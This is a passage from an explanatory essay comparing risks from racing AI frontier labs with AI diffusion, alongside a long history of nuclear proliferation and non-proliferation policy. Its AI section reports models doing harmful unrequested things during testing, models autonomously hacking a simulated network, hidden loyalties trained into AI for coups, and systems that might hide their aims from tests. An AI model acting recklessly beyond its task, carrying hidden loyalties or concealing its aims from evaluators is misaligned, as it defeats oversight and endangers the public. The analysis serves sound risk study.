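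As far as Anthropic could tell, its models were pursuing the tasks it had set, not secret aims of their own, so the incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of rebellion. They still support part of the loss-of-control argument, because models did harmful things that nobody had asked for, and in at least one case the developer took months to notice. The testers had switched off or left out the cyber safeguards used in the public versions, so the incidents don't show how often those versions would do the same.

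Hacking ability has risen since then. In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

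AISI was testing ability, and both models did what it asked. But the result means that any future loss of control could do far more damage, because a reckless model could break into well-protected networks. The result also supports the case against diffusion, because open-weight models will probably have this ability within a year if they keep trailing the frontier by as much as they do now.

### Seizing power with a loyal AI workforce

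A leading AI system could also be dangerous by doing exactly what its owners want. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could take over a country with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Seizing power has always required the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but an AI workforce could replace them.

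Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of risk. An institution's leaders could deploy AI loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI that others then use, for instance in the armed forces. Or a few people could have sole access to the abilities needed for a coup. Because of these risks, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, describes the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies.

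More competition would solve only part of this problem. If five companies had equally good models, none could easily overpower the rest. But one executive might still control everything their company's models did, and a hidden loyalty in a model could spread further if many customers used it. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat concentration within a leading project separately from concentration between projects.

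Control of the frontier also gives companies a more ordinary kind of power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a few private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could have secretly made a model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but thinks more researchers would find more errors. He wants a well-funded public research effort with access to frontier-scale compute.

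The argument about coups depends on AI systems more capable than today's, and on a lead large enough to overcome an army, the courts and public resistance as well as rival companies. Konwinski's example shows that a company can misuse its position without such a lead, but that criticism can still make it back down.

A capability lag that stays the same in months could become more dangerous if progress sped up. If METR's doubling time fell by half, a leader seven months ahead could do tasks about 15 times as long as a follower could, rather than four times as long. A lead that now gives only a commercial advantage might then be decisive.

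### Attacking before a rival wins

If one state seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, another might attack to prevent it, even if neither wanted a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. The one that is behind in AI has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost it 20, so fighting now is worth 30 to it. If it waits, it can expect 10 if its rival builds a decisive AI system and 50 if the rival fails. Let q be the chance that the rival succeeds. Waiting is then worth:

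50 − 40q

If q is above one half, this is less than 30, and the state would do better to attack. If the state would lose 60 in the war, as it might against a nuclear power, it would do better to wait at any value of q.

Frontier escalation could make an attack more likely by increasing q, or merely by making q seem higher. The state in the example acts on what it believes, and because it can't see inside its rival's laboratories, it could overestimate how close the rival was. Nuclear weapons would normally deter an attack, but they would deter less if AI seemed likely to let one side find or disable the other's nuclear forces.

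This argument has less direct evidence than the other two. Neither METR's assessment nor the hacking incidents show what a government would do if it thought it was losing. The argument also requires all of the following to be true: AI can decide a conflict, a rival sees it coming, and an attack would stop it. Destroying a data centre might not be enough if copies of the model existed elsewhere, and sabotage could be a less dangerous option than open war.

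### Watching the few, and using the time they are ahead

People who worry less about the frontier point out that a handful of developers is much easier to watch than millions of users. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a developer closely, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. According to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours.

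So far, though, most of this scrutiny has depended on the developers' consent. Anthropic invited METR in and decided what the public could read. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Outside reviewers have nevertheless found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out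 almost four months after the date it assessed, about as long as some estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models.

A lead also gives the front-runner time to warn others. In the same Astral Codex Ten post that favours waiting for small disasters, Scott Alexander argues that if closed models were under control and open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have about six months to help people prepare. This is a better reply to worries about diffusion than to worries about escalation, because it depends on the leaders having already solved the problem of control. Alexander writes that nobody currently knows how to do that.

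The third reply is that the known incidents did limited harm. Developers and testers discovered them, told the public and changed their procedures, which is how dangerous industries usually learn. AISI, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. But this kind of learning works only if early failures are visible and small. A system that could recognise tests and hide its aims might cause a major incident without any minor ones first. None of the incidents so far shows that such a system exists.

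### What the race does to those replies

Competition makes a lead less useful for safety. A developer that is four months ahead and stops for four months to test its model gives up the whole lead. It can wait that long only if its rivals wait too or it is willing to let them catch up. A rival close behind is therefore a reason to take fewer precautions, as in the formal race model.

A company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still speed up, as Anthropic's plans before its stock market listing illustrate. In September, during METR's assessment, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will host evaluators even if its competitors don't, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. It also expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to automate its research.

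Rivalry also makes developers harder to monitor. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since publishing the methods could speed up the race, but the redactions leave the public and foreign governments with less evidence about how close frontier models are to being dangerous.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) is more reassuring. OpenAI had an automated "research intern" by September and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people still set its priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. That control matters only if they are willing to pause when a competitor isn't. Altman's quick agreement on evaluators suggests that rivals can accept a restriction when it applies to all of them, though accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice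 than pausing.

A longer lead for one developer would ease the race, and with it the danger of losing control of AI, but would increase the dangers of a coup and war. A developer two years ahead would have plenty of time for safety work, but also the best opportunity to seize power, and its country's rivals would have more reason to attack. If several developers were level, a coup would be harder and attacking any one of them would be less useful, but each would have more reason to cut precautions. The three dangers are unlikely to all be at their highest at once, so they can't simply be added together.

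### What would have to be true for escalation to dominate

How dangerous frontier escalation must be to outweigh diffusion depends on how one measures risk. Righetti estimated that small-scale bioterrorism with future AI would carry about a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic and 14,000 expected deaths a year. If only the chance of any catastrophe counted, frontier escalation would have to pose a risk of more than 1% a year to be the greater danger.

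Frontier escalation needs a far lower probability to rank as the greater danger by expected deaths. A loss of control that killed all 8 billion people would match Righetti's central estimate at a yearly probability of about one in 570,000, and the top of Righetti's range at about one in 26,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small. Righetti's figures also leave out hacking and attacks by organised groups. Including those would raise the probability needed, as would a small chance that a downloaded model could lead to extinction. The comparison mainly shows that anyone who takes human extinction from frontier AI seriously at all will probably rank escalation first by expected deaths.

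Ranking frontier escalation first on the chance of catastrophe as well requires believing that AI research will keep accelerating until the leaders have systems they can't control, or systems that a few people could use to overpower everyone else. The single doubling of pace that METR estimates for Anthropic is not enough to establish either. Each speed-up would have to lead to further speed-ups despite limits on compute, and safety research would have to fall behind.

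The catastrophe would also have to come while the leaders were still ahead. If their systems remained controllable until others had equally capable ones, the same loss of control could happen in any of many places, and wide diffusion would be at least as much to blame. War between states is an exception, because a state could attack before the system it feared existed.

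## Which kind of nuclear spread brought catastrophe closer?

The nuclear record can only suggest which kind of proliferation came closer to catastrophe, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The best-known dispute about this is between the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, over whether new nuclear states make war more likely.

### Why Waltz thought more nuclear states might be safer

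In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than no spread or a rapid one. A government that misjudges a nuclear war may lose its cities, rather than just some territory as in a conventional war. It can see this without a precise estimate of its enemy's strength, because even a few surviving warheads could do more damage than any conquest would be worth.

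Waltz thought this reasoning would restrain new nuclear states as well as old ones. He worried little about unstable governments, because building a bomb takes years of steady work that such governments rarely manage. If a nuclear state fell into civil war, he couldn't see what the factions would gain from using the bomb on their own country.

Waltz worried little about large arsenals either, because he believed that neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, however many weapons it built. By his figures, the United States had nearly 10,000 warheads in 1978, although the 1,000 or so on six submarines could have destroyed about 75% of Soviet industrial targets. He blamed the arms race mainly on plans to fight a nuclear war rather than just deter one. He thought sensible behaviour by the superpowers mattered more than stopping the spread of weapons to other states.

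### Why Sagan expected organisations to fail

Sagan accepts that leaders want to avoid nuclear war, but points out that military organisations handle the weapons. In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter in a book with Waltz, he argues that stable deterrence has three requirements. States must not attack a rival that is still building its arsenal, each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike, and the weapons must not be launched by accident or without permission. Sagan thinks military habits and interests threaten all three.

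Military officers are more likely than civilians to think war is inevitable, so they are more likely to want to fight before an enemy grows stronger. In 1954, the head of the US Air Force, Nathan Twining, recommended attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, but President Eisenhower refused. Sagan doubts that civilians in every new nuclear state would have enough control over the armed forces to reject such a recommendation.

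Routines can also reveal hidden weapons. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, describes how American analysts found Soviet missile silos by looking for roads with unusually wide curves, which trucks carrying long missiles needed in order to turn. Pakistani builders later gave away missile locations in the same way.

Sagan's argument about accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are almost bound to happen in systems that are complex and leave little time to correct a mistake. Extra safety measures can make such systems even more complex. For example, the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over its radar base at Thule, Greenland, to check whether a loss of contact with the base meant a Soviet attack. If the bomber had crashed and its weapons had exploded, the result would have looked like such an attack. One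 of these bombers crashed near the base in January 1968, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more accidents than established ones. They tend to have less money for safety devices and more secretive programmes. Their enemies also tend to be just across the border, which leaves them only minutes to check a warning of attack. UN inspectors who studied Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought a rifle bullet might set it off.

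However, much of Sagan's best evidence concerns the United States. He chose it partly because more records are available and partly because problems that occur under strong civilian control are likely to be worse where that control is weaker. His theory is therefore also an argument against large arsenals, which involve more people and equipment and can be ready to launch within minutes. Sagan recommends that the United States and Russia copy some of the newer nuclear states by keeping very small arsenals, with warheads stored away from their missiles.

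### What happened between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are the best test of the two theories because they are neighbours with a long history of war. In the winter of 1986–87, before either had declared a nuclear arsenal, India held a military exercise, Brasstacks, with about 250,000 troops near the border. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces.

The usual explanation is that Pakistan misread the exercise, but Sagan argues that India's army chief, Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped to provoke Pakistan and so gain an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme. His evidence includes the memoirs of an Indian general who said that the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, didn't know about the plan. Gandhi later discussed an attack with Sundarji and a few officials, but decided against it after an adviser warned there was too much to lose. If Sagan is right about Sundarji, the crisis supports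 his theory about officers, but its outcome also fits Waltz's theory about leaders.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near the Indian town of Kargil. More than 1,000 soldiers died in the fighting. India prepared for a larger offensive, and Pakistan's foreign secretary threatened to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Indian officers believed that Pakistan had begun to ready its nuclear forces. The fighting ended after Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton and agreed to withdraw.

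Kargil disproved the claim by some of Waltz's supporters that nuclear states never fight wars with each other. It didn't disprove Waltz's own view that they avoid large wars, since India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. But according to Sagan, Pakistan's generals had started the operation because they thought nuclear weapons would prevent a wider war. This is the stability-instability paradox, in which confidence that nobody will use nuclear weapons makes smaller wars seem safer. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) reaches a matching result with a formal model in which a stronger incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely.

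India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. They attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, including some strikes far outside Kashmir, before agreeing to a ceasefire. The fighting in 1999 lasted much longer, but India had kept its attacks to its own side of the Line of Control. Deterrence may have ended the 2025 conflict quickly, but it didn't stop the two countries from attacking each other's territory.

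Sagan's first requirement is also relevant to Iran. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, and UN experts condemned the attacks as a violation of international law (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025). Horizontal proliferation can therefore cause fighting before a new nuclear state exists. But elected leaders ordered these attacks, so this case doesn't support Sagan's view that the main pressure for preventive war comes from military officers.

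### Close calls between the superpowers

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Sagan found several incidents during the crisis that neither government had intended:

- The US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled earlier. Nobody considered that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.
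- Officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authorisation. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.
- Radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Someone had put a training tape into the live warning system, and the mistake became clear only when nothing exploded.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were coming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

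In these incidents, the superpowers had thousands of weapons ready to launch, so a technical fault could have started a war that neither side wanted. In the South Asian crises, India and Pakistan were already fighting, and the danger was that the losing side would turn to nuclear weapons.

### Why close calls are poor statistics

The newer nuclear states appear to have a worse record than the superpowers, though the comparison depends on which events one counts. Kargil and the fighting of May 2025 make two serious cases in the 28 years since the 1998 tests, or one every 14 years. The Cuban crisis and the 1983 false alarm make two in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, or about one every 38 years. Counting each of Sagan's three incidents from 1962 separately would double the superpowers' total.

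Secrecy also affects the count. Researchers know about many American mistakes because the records eventually became available. India and Pakistan may have had false alarms that nobody outside their armed forces has heard of.

Even a complete list of events would not show how close each one came to causing a nuclear war. The 1983 alarm could mean that the world survived because one man guessed correctly, or that human judgement worked as a safeguard and other officers would have stopped the mistake if he had guessed wrong.

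The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence too. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the superpowers would have had a 46% chance of avoiding it for 77 years, and India and Pakistan a 75% chance of avoiding it for 28. If the yearly risk had been above about 4% for the superpowers, or about 10% for India and Pakistan, their chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been less than one in twenty. India and Pakistan's shorter record therefore allows for a higher risk, but doesn't show that the risk is higher.

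This is also why *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate unfair to Waltz, who has to be right every time while Sagan has to be right only once.

### Do nuclear weapons change how often states fight?

Ordinary wars and smaller clashes are more common than nuclear close calls, so they give researchers more data. An earlier statistical study suggested that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, traced this figure to a computational error. Using different methods, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

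This means that Waltz's confidence needs other support, but it doesn't prove that nuclear weapons have no effect. There are few pairs of nuclear states and few wars, so deterrence could prevent a fair number of wars without producing a statistically significant result.

Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think nuclear states develop wider interests and so get into more disputes. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* challenges this result, arguing that it depends on including every possible pair of states and on not allowing enough for lasting differences between them. Most pairs are too far apart or have too little to argue about to fight at all, so including them can distort the comparison. The effect was less robust with other methods.

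In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) suggest that earlier studies got mixed results because they left out indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. They found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight this way. Nuclear weapons might therefore move some fighting elsewhere rather than prevent it.

These studies mainly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, so they provide little evidence on whether a state with 5,000 warheads is more dangerous than one with 200.

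### How many people a nuclear war could kill

The number of deaths depends most on arsenal size. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world, block sunlight and cool the Earth. Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled the effect on food in six scenarios in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022). Three of the scenarios show the range of results.

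| Scenario | Weapons used | Soot | Deaths from explosions | People left without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest India–Pakistan war | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| Larger India–Pakistan war | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| US–Russia war | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

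The world would lose about 7% of its food calories in the smallest war and about 90% within three to four years in the largest. Most of the deaths would occur in countries that had taken no part in the war.

The amount of soot is the most disputed part of the calculation. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, with little effect on the climate. Robock and others replied that the simulated area had too little material to burn. The famine figures also assume that international food trade stops and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Xia and colleagues tested other responses, such as wasting less food, but found that they would help only a little.

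If the soot estimates are much too high, the smallest war might cause no global famine. The US–Russia war would still be the deadliest, because its explosions alone would kill nearly three times as many people as those in the larger India–Pakistan war.

The two India–Pakistan scenarios also show that horizontal and vertical proliferation can combine. A war between the two countries leaves about eight times as many people without food when it is fought with more and bigger weapons. A new nuclear state may begin with a few small bombs, but it becomes more dangerous if it starts its own arms race.

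### Where forecasters expect a nuclear war to start

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

Participants also divided the probability of being the main cause of such a catastrophe, if one happened, among different conflicts. Open Nuclear Network, which helped run the survey, reports the averages in its summary, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

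| Conflict | Share of the risk |
|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 26% |
| Korean Peninsula | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 19% |
| Israel and Iran | 14% |
| China and the United States | 13% |

The two conflicts between established nuclear powers account for 39% of the risk. The other three each involve a newer nuclear state or a possible future one, and together they account for 53%. Participants made these forecasts before the fighting of May 2025 and the attacks on Iran.

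Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. If Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the median expert would raise the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of 1.5, and the median superforecaster by 1.2. For any other new nuclear state, the factors were 1.3 and 1.2. For a rise in the world's total to more than 15,000 weapons, the factor was only 1.1 for both groups.

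The question was only about adding weapons to arsenals that could already destroy most cities, so it would be a mistake to conclude that large arsenals hardly matter. The factors also don't measure cause and effect, because a new nuclear state might partly be a sign that international relations had already become more dangerous.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) stresses the difficulty of forecasting such rare events. The forecasts are also hard to check. In a 2005 survey, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred, but that was also the most likely outcome if the forecast was right.

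### Putting likelihood and severity together

The survey counts a war that kills 11 million people the same as one that kills 5 billion, but Xia and colleagues' figures make it possible to weight the forecasts by severity. If every Russia-NATO catastrophe became a full-scale war, that pair's 26% share of the risk would account for about 1.4 billion expected famine deaths per nuclear catastrophe. India and Pakistan's 19% share would account for about 400 million in the larger scenario and 50 million in the smallest.

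This ranking depends on how often a war between Russia and NATO would reach full scale. If fewer than about three in ten such wars did, and every war between India and Pakistan followed the larger scenario, war between India and Pakistan would account for more of the expected deaths.

Vertical proliferation made the worst outcome possible. Only the arsenals that the United States and the Soviet Union built up could have threatened most of humanity, and false alarms brought those arsenals close to use. Horizontal proliferation added pairs of enemies that could start a nuclear war, and the newer pairs have done more of the recent fighting. A tenth nuclear state would form nine new pairs, but most would add little danger, since the risk would depend mainly on how many of the other nine were its enemies.

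## Did the non-proliferation regime keep the number of nuclear states low?

Nuclear weapons have spread to new states much more slowly than most experts expected in the 1960s. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them then. About seven states had them by the end of the 1970s, and nine do today: the original four plus China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

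The non-proliferation regime consists of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the inspections, export controls, alliances and penalties that support it. The regime probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low, but the gap between the forecast number and the actual number is a poor measure of how much it helped.

### What the forecasters got wrong

A month before Kennedy's warning, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him a secret memorandum forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviews six decades of such forecasts, including McNamara's.

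| Forecast | States named | Those that got weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 that could build a few bombs within five years | France, China, India |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 that might get weapons within a decade | China, Israel, India, South Africa |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 8 that might get weapons between 1975 and 1985 | Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and incentives to build nuclear explosives | Pakistan, South Africa |

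Even the successful predictions often got the timing wrong. Of the countries in McNamara's forecast, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by his deadline of 1973. Beaton, a British scholar, thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

Yusuf finds that the early forecasters put too much weight on technology and too little on whether governments wanted the bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. His observation described the first three cases reasonably well but was a poor basis for predicting the next thirty.

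Motives were hard to judge too. McNamara rated five of his eight states as having low or unclear motivation, but two of those five, India and South Africa, later built weapons. In 1962, Beaton and his colleague John Maddox gave India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as examples of capable states that had chosen not to build the bomb, but Israel had one five years later.

The forecasts therefore don't show how many nuclear states there would have been without the regime. Agreement among them adds little evidence, because the forecasters may all have made the same mistake. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a single view of the nuclear past and future.

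### How many states tried, and how many stopped

Six states built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the NPT came into force in 1970, or about one every four years. Four more (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) have done so in the 56 years since, or one every 14 years. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited when the Soviet Union broke up.

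The number of states starting nuclear weapons programmes also fell, from nearly a dozen between 1960 and 1980 to only a couple over the next three decades, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies sanctions.

Several states ended their nuclear weapons programmes before they had a bomb. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan as allies or partners that the United States coerced or persuaded out of their programmes. Iraq and Libya also had secret programmes that ended without a weapon. Nobody has a reliable full count, because governments hide these programmes and scholars disagree about when one begins.

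### What the regime does to a government that wants the bomb

To build a bomb, a government has to want one, obtain enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and finish before anyone stops it. The non-proliferation regime tries to interfere at each stage.

Security guarantees make a bomb less attractive. Carl Robichaud explains in the magazine Asterisk that after India's first nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to protect allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. The American promises may not have been enough by themselves. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Hal Brands asks how much West Germany and South Korea relied on the guarantee and how much on the American troops stationed there.

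Export controls make nuclear material harder to get. India's 1974 test showed officials in Washington that peaceful nuclear exports could help a country make a bomb. Later that year, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary rules for sensitive exports. Smugglers could still get around these rules. A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, ran an illicit supply network that became public in 2003. Robichaud thinks the controls still held up surprisingly well against it.

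IAEA inspections make cheating easier to detect, but for decades inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the coalition found that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test, even though it was a party to the NPT.

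The IAEA then began looking for undeclared material as well as checking declared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. More than 130 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse. Inspectors also largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, which Israel bombed in 2007.

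Sanctions and military strikes are meant to stop a government that pursues nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation regime. The United Nations has imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but discoveries in 1991 showed that the bombing hadn't ended Iraq's programme.

Finally, many governments regard acquiring nuclear weapons as illegitimate. Robichaud thinks this norm may matter more than guarantees, controls or penalties. It can reassure governments that would rather not build a bomb but might do so if they feared that a neighbour would. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually gave one another this reassurance by joining a 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the region. The norm's effect is hard to measure, though, because a government that obeys it looks the same as one that never wanted a bomb.

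### Why Taiwan stopped and North Korea did not

Taiwan relied on the United States for protection from China, and in the 1970s and 1980s Washington used this dependence to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons work. According to *Proliferation Among Friends* (2013), repeated threats to abandon Taiwan or cut off help for its civilian nuclear industry did not change the government's determination to get the bomb. The work stopped because the United States forced Taiwan to accept intrusive inspections.

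Threats and inspections are hard to separate in this case, because Taiwan would have had little reason to admit the inspectors if it hadn't needed American protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) suggests that secrecy may also have helped. Although Taiwan's leader, Chiang, was an autocrat, he had less reason to worry about public opinion when the pressure was private. By then there was also broad international agreement that countries shouldn't start extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing.

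North Korea had joined the NPT, and inspectors discovered in the 1990s that it had secretly extracted plutonium. This gave other governments years of warning, but they could not halt the program permanently. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had little American trade or aid to lose, and sanctions imposed from 2002 on failed to stop it.

Pakistan got the bomb partly because the United States had other priorities. Washington imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Harold Brown, then the US defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

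The pressure on Taiwan therefore depended on Taiwan's reliance on the United States and on American willingness to use the influence that came with it. North Korea didn't rely on the United States, and the United States was unwilling to use the influence it had over Pakistan.

### Does the treaty restrain states, or attract restrained ones?

No state has built a nuclear weapon while it was bound by the NPT and subject to its inspections. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it seems, because states choose whether to join, and a state that doesn't want a bomb gives up nothing by promising not to build one. The political scientist Richard Betts argues that the treaty is a result of restraint rather than a cause of it.

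A made-up example shows how misleading the record could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a bomb, and that at any time one in five of those 20 is working on one, whether or not it has joined a treaty. The other 80 states all join, along with five of the 20. One of the 85 members (1.2%) would then be working on a bomb, compared with three of the 15 non-members (20%). The treaty would seem to cut the risk by more than 90% even though it had no effect.

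Researchers have tried to address this problem with statistics. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

The same article considers a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the most advanced attempt. Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate case and used a range of characteristics to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar. If two countries were about equally likely to join but only one did, the treaty is more likely to explain a later difference in their behaviour.

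In Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched sample, countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. Members were also significantly less likely to succeed in getting a weapon.

Matching can account only for characteristics that researchers can measure. The most important characteristic, whether a government privately wants a bomb, is hard to measure because the governments that want one are the most likely to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so the treaty is unlikely to have increased proliferation. But hidden differences could still account for much of the gap between 6.65% and 1.14%. The number of nuclear programmes is also small, so reclassifying a handful of them can change the results.

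A treaty could also affect states that never join it. A non-member may not want a bomb if inspections reassure it that its neighbours aren't building one. Comparing members with non-members would then understate the treaty's effect.

The case histories support a modest version of Fuhrmann and Lupu's conclusion. Inspectors provided information about North Korea and Iran that other governments acted on, and they verified disarmament in Iraq and Libya. They could do this partly because these states had signed a treaty that required inspections. These cases don't show that most of the treaty's parties would have built weapons without it.

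### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

American sanctions against existing weapons programmes succeeded in only three of the 22 cases that Nicholas Miller examined in his book *Stopping the Bomb*, according to a review by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that sanctions have been much more successful than this low rate suggests.

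In the mid-1970s, Congress passed laws that made American economic and military support conditional on not seeking nuclear weapons. This gave governments that depended on that support good reason not to start a programme. The states that went ahead anyway were mostly isolated and had already decided they could withstand sanctions, so imposing them did little to change their minds.

Suppose that 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start programmes and face sanctions, which stop one. Anyone who looked only at the sanctions imposed would count one success in five, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

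Miller tested this argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that dependence on the United States started to discourage weapons programmes once the threat became credible in the late 1970s, as his theory predicts. The theory also explains some of the exceptions. Taiwan and South Korea began their programmes before Congress passed the laws, so they hadn't expected the penalties and gave in when they faced them. Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down because sanctions by many countries hurt them more than they had expected.

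Other scholars mostly accept that the threats mattered but question how much. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time as the American laws, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Fuhrmann raises a similar problem with the NPT, which had come into force only a few years earlier. Miller accounted for which countries had joined it, but the treaty might also have made threats of sanctions against any country more believable.

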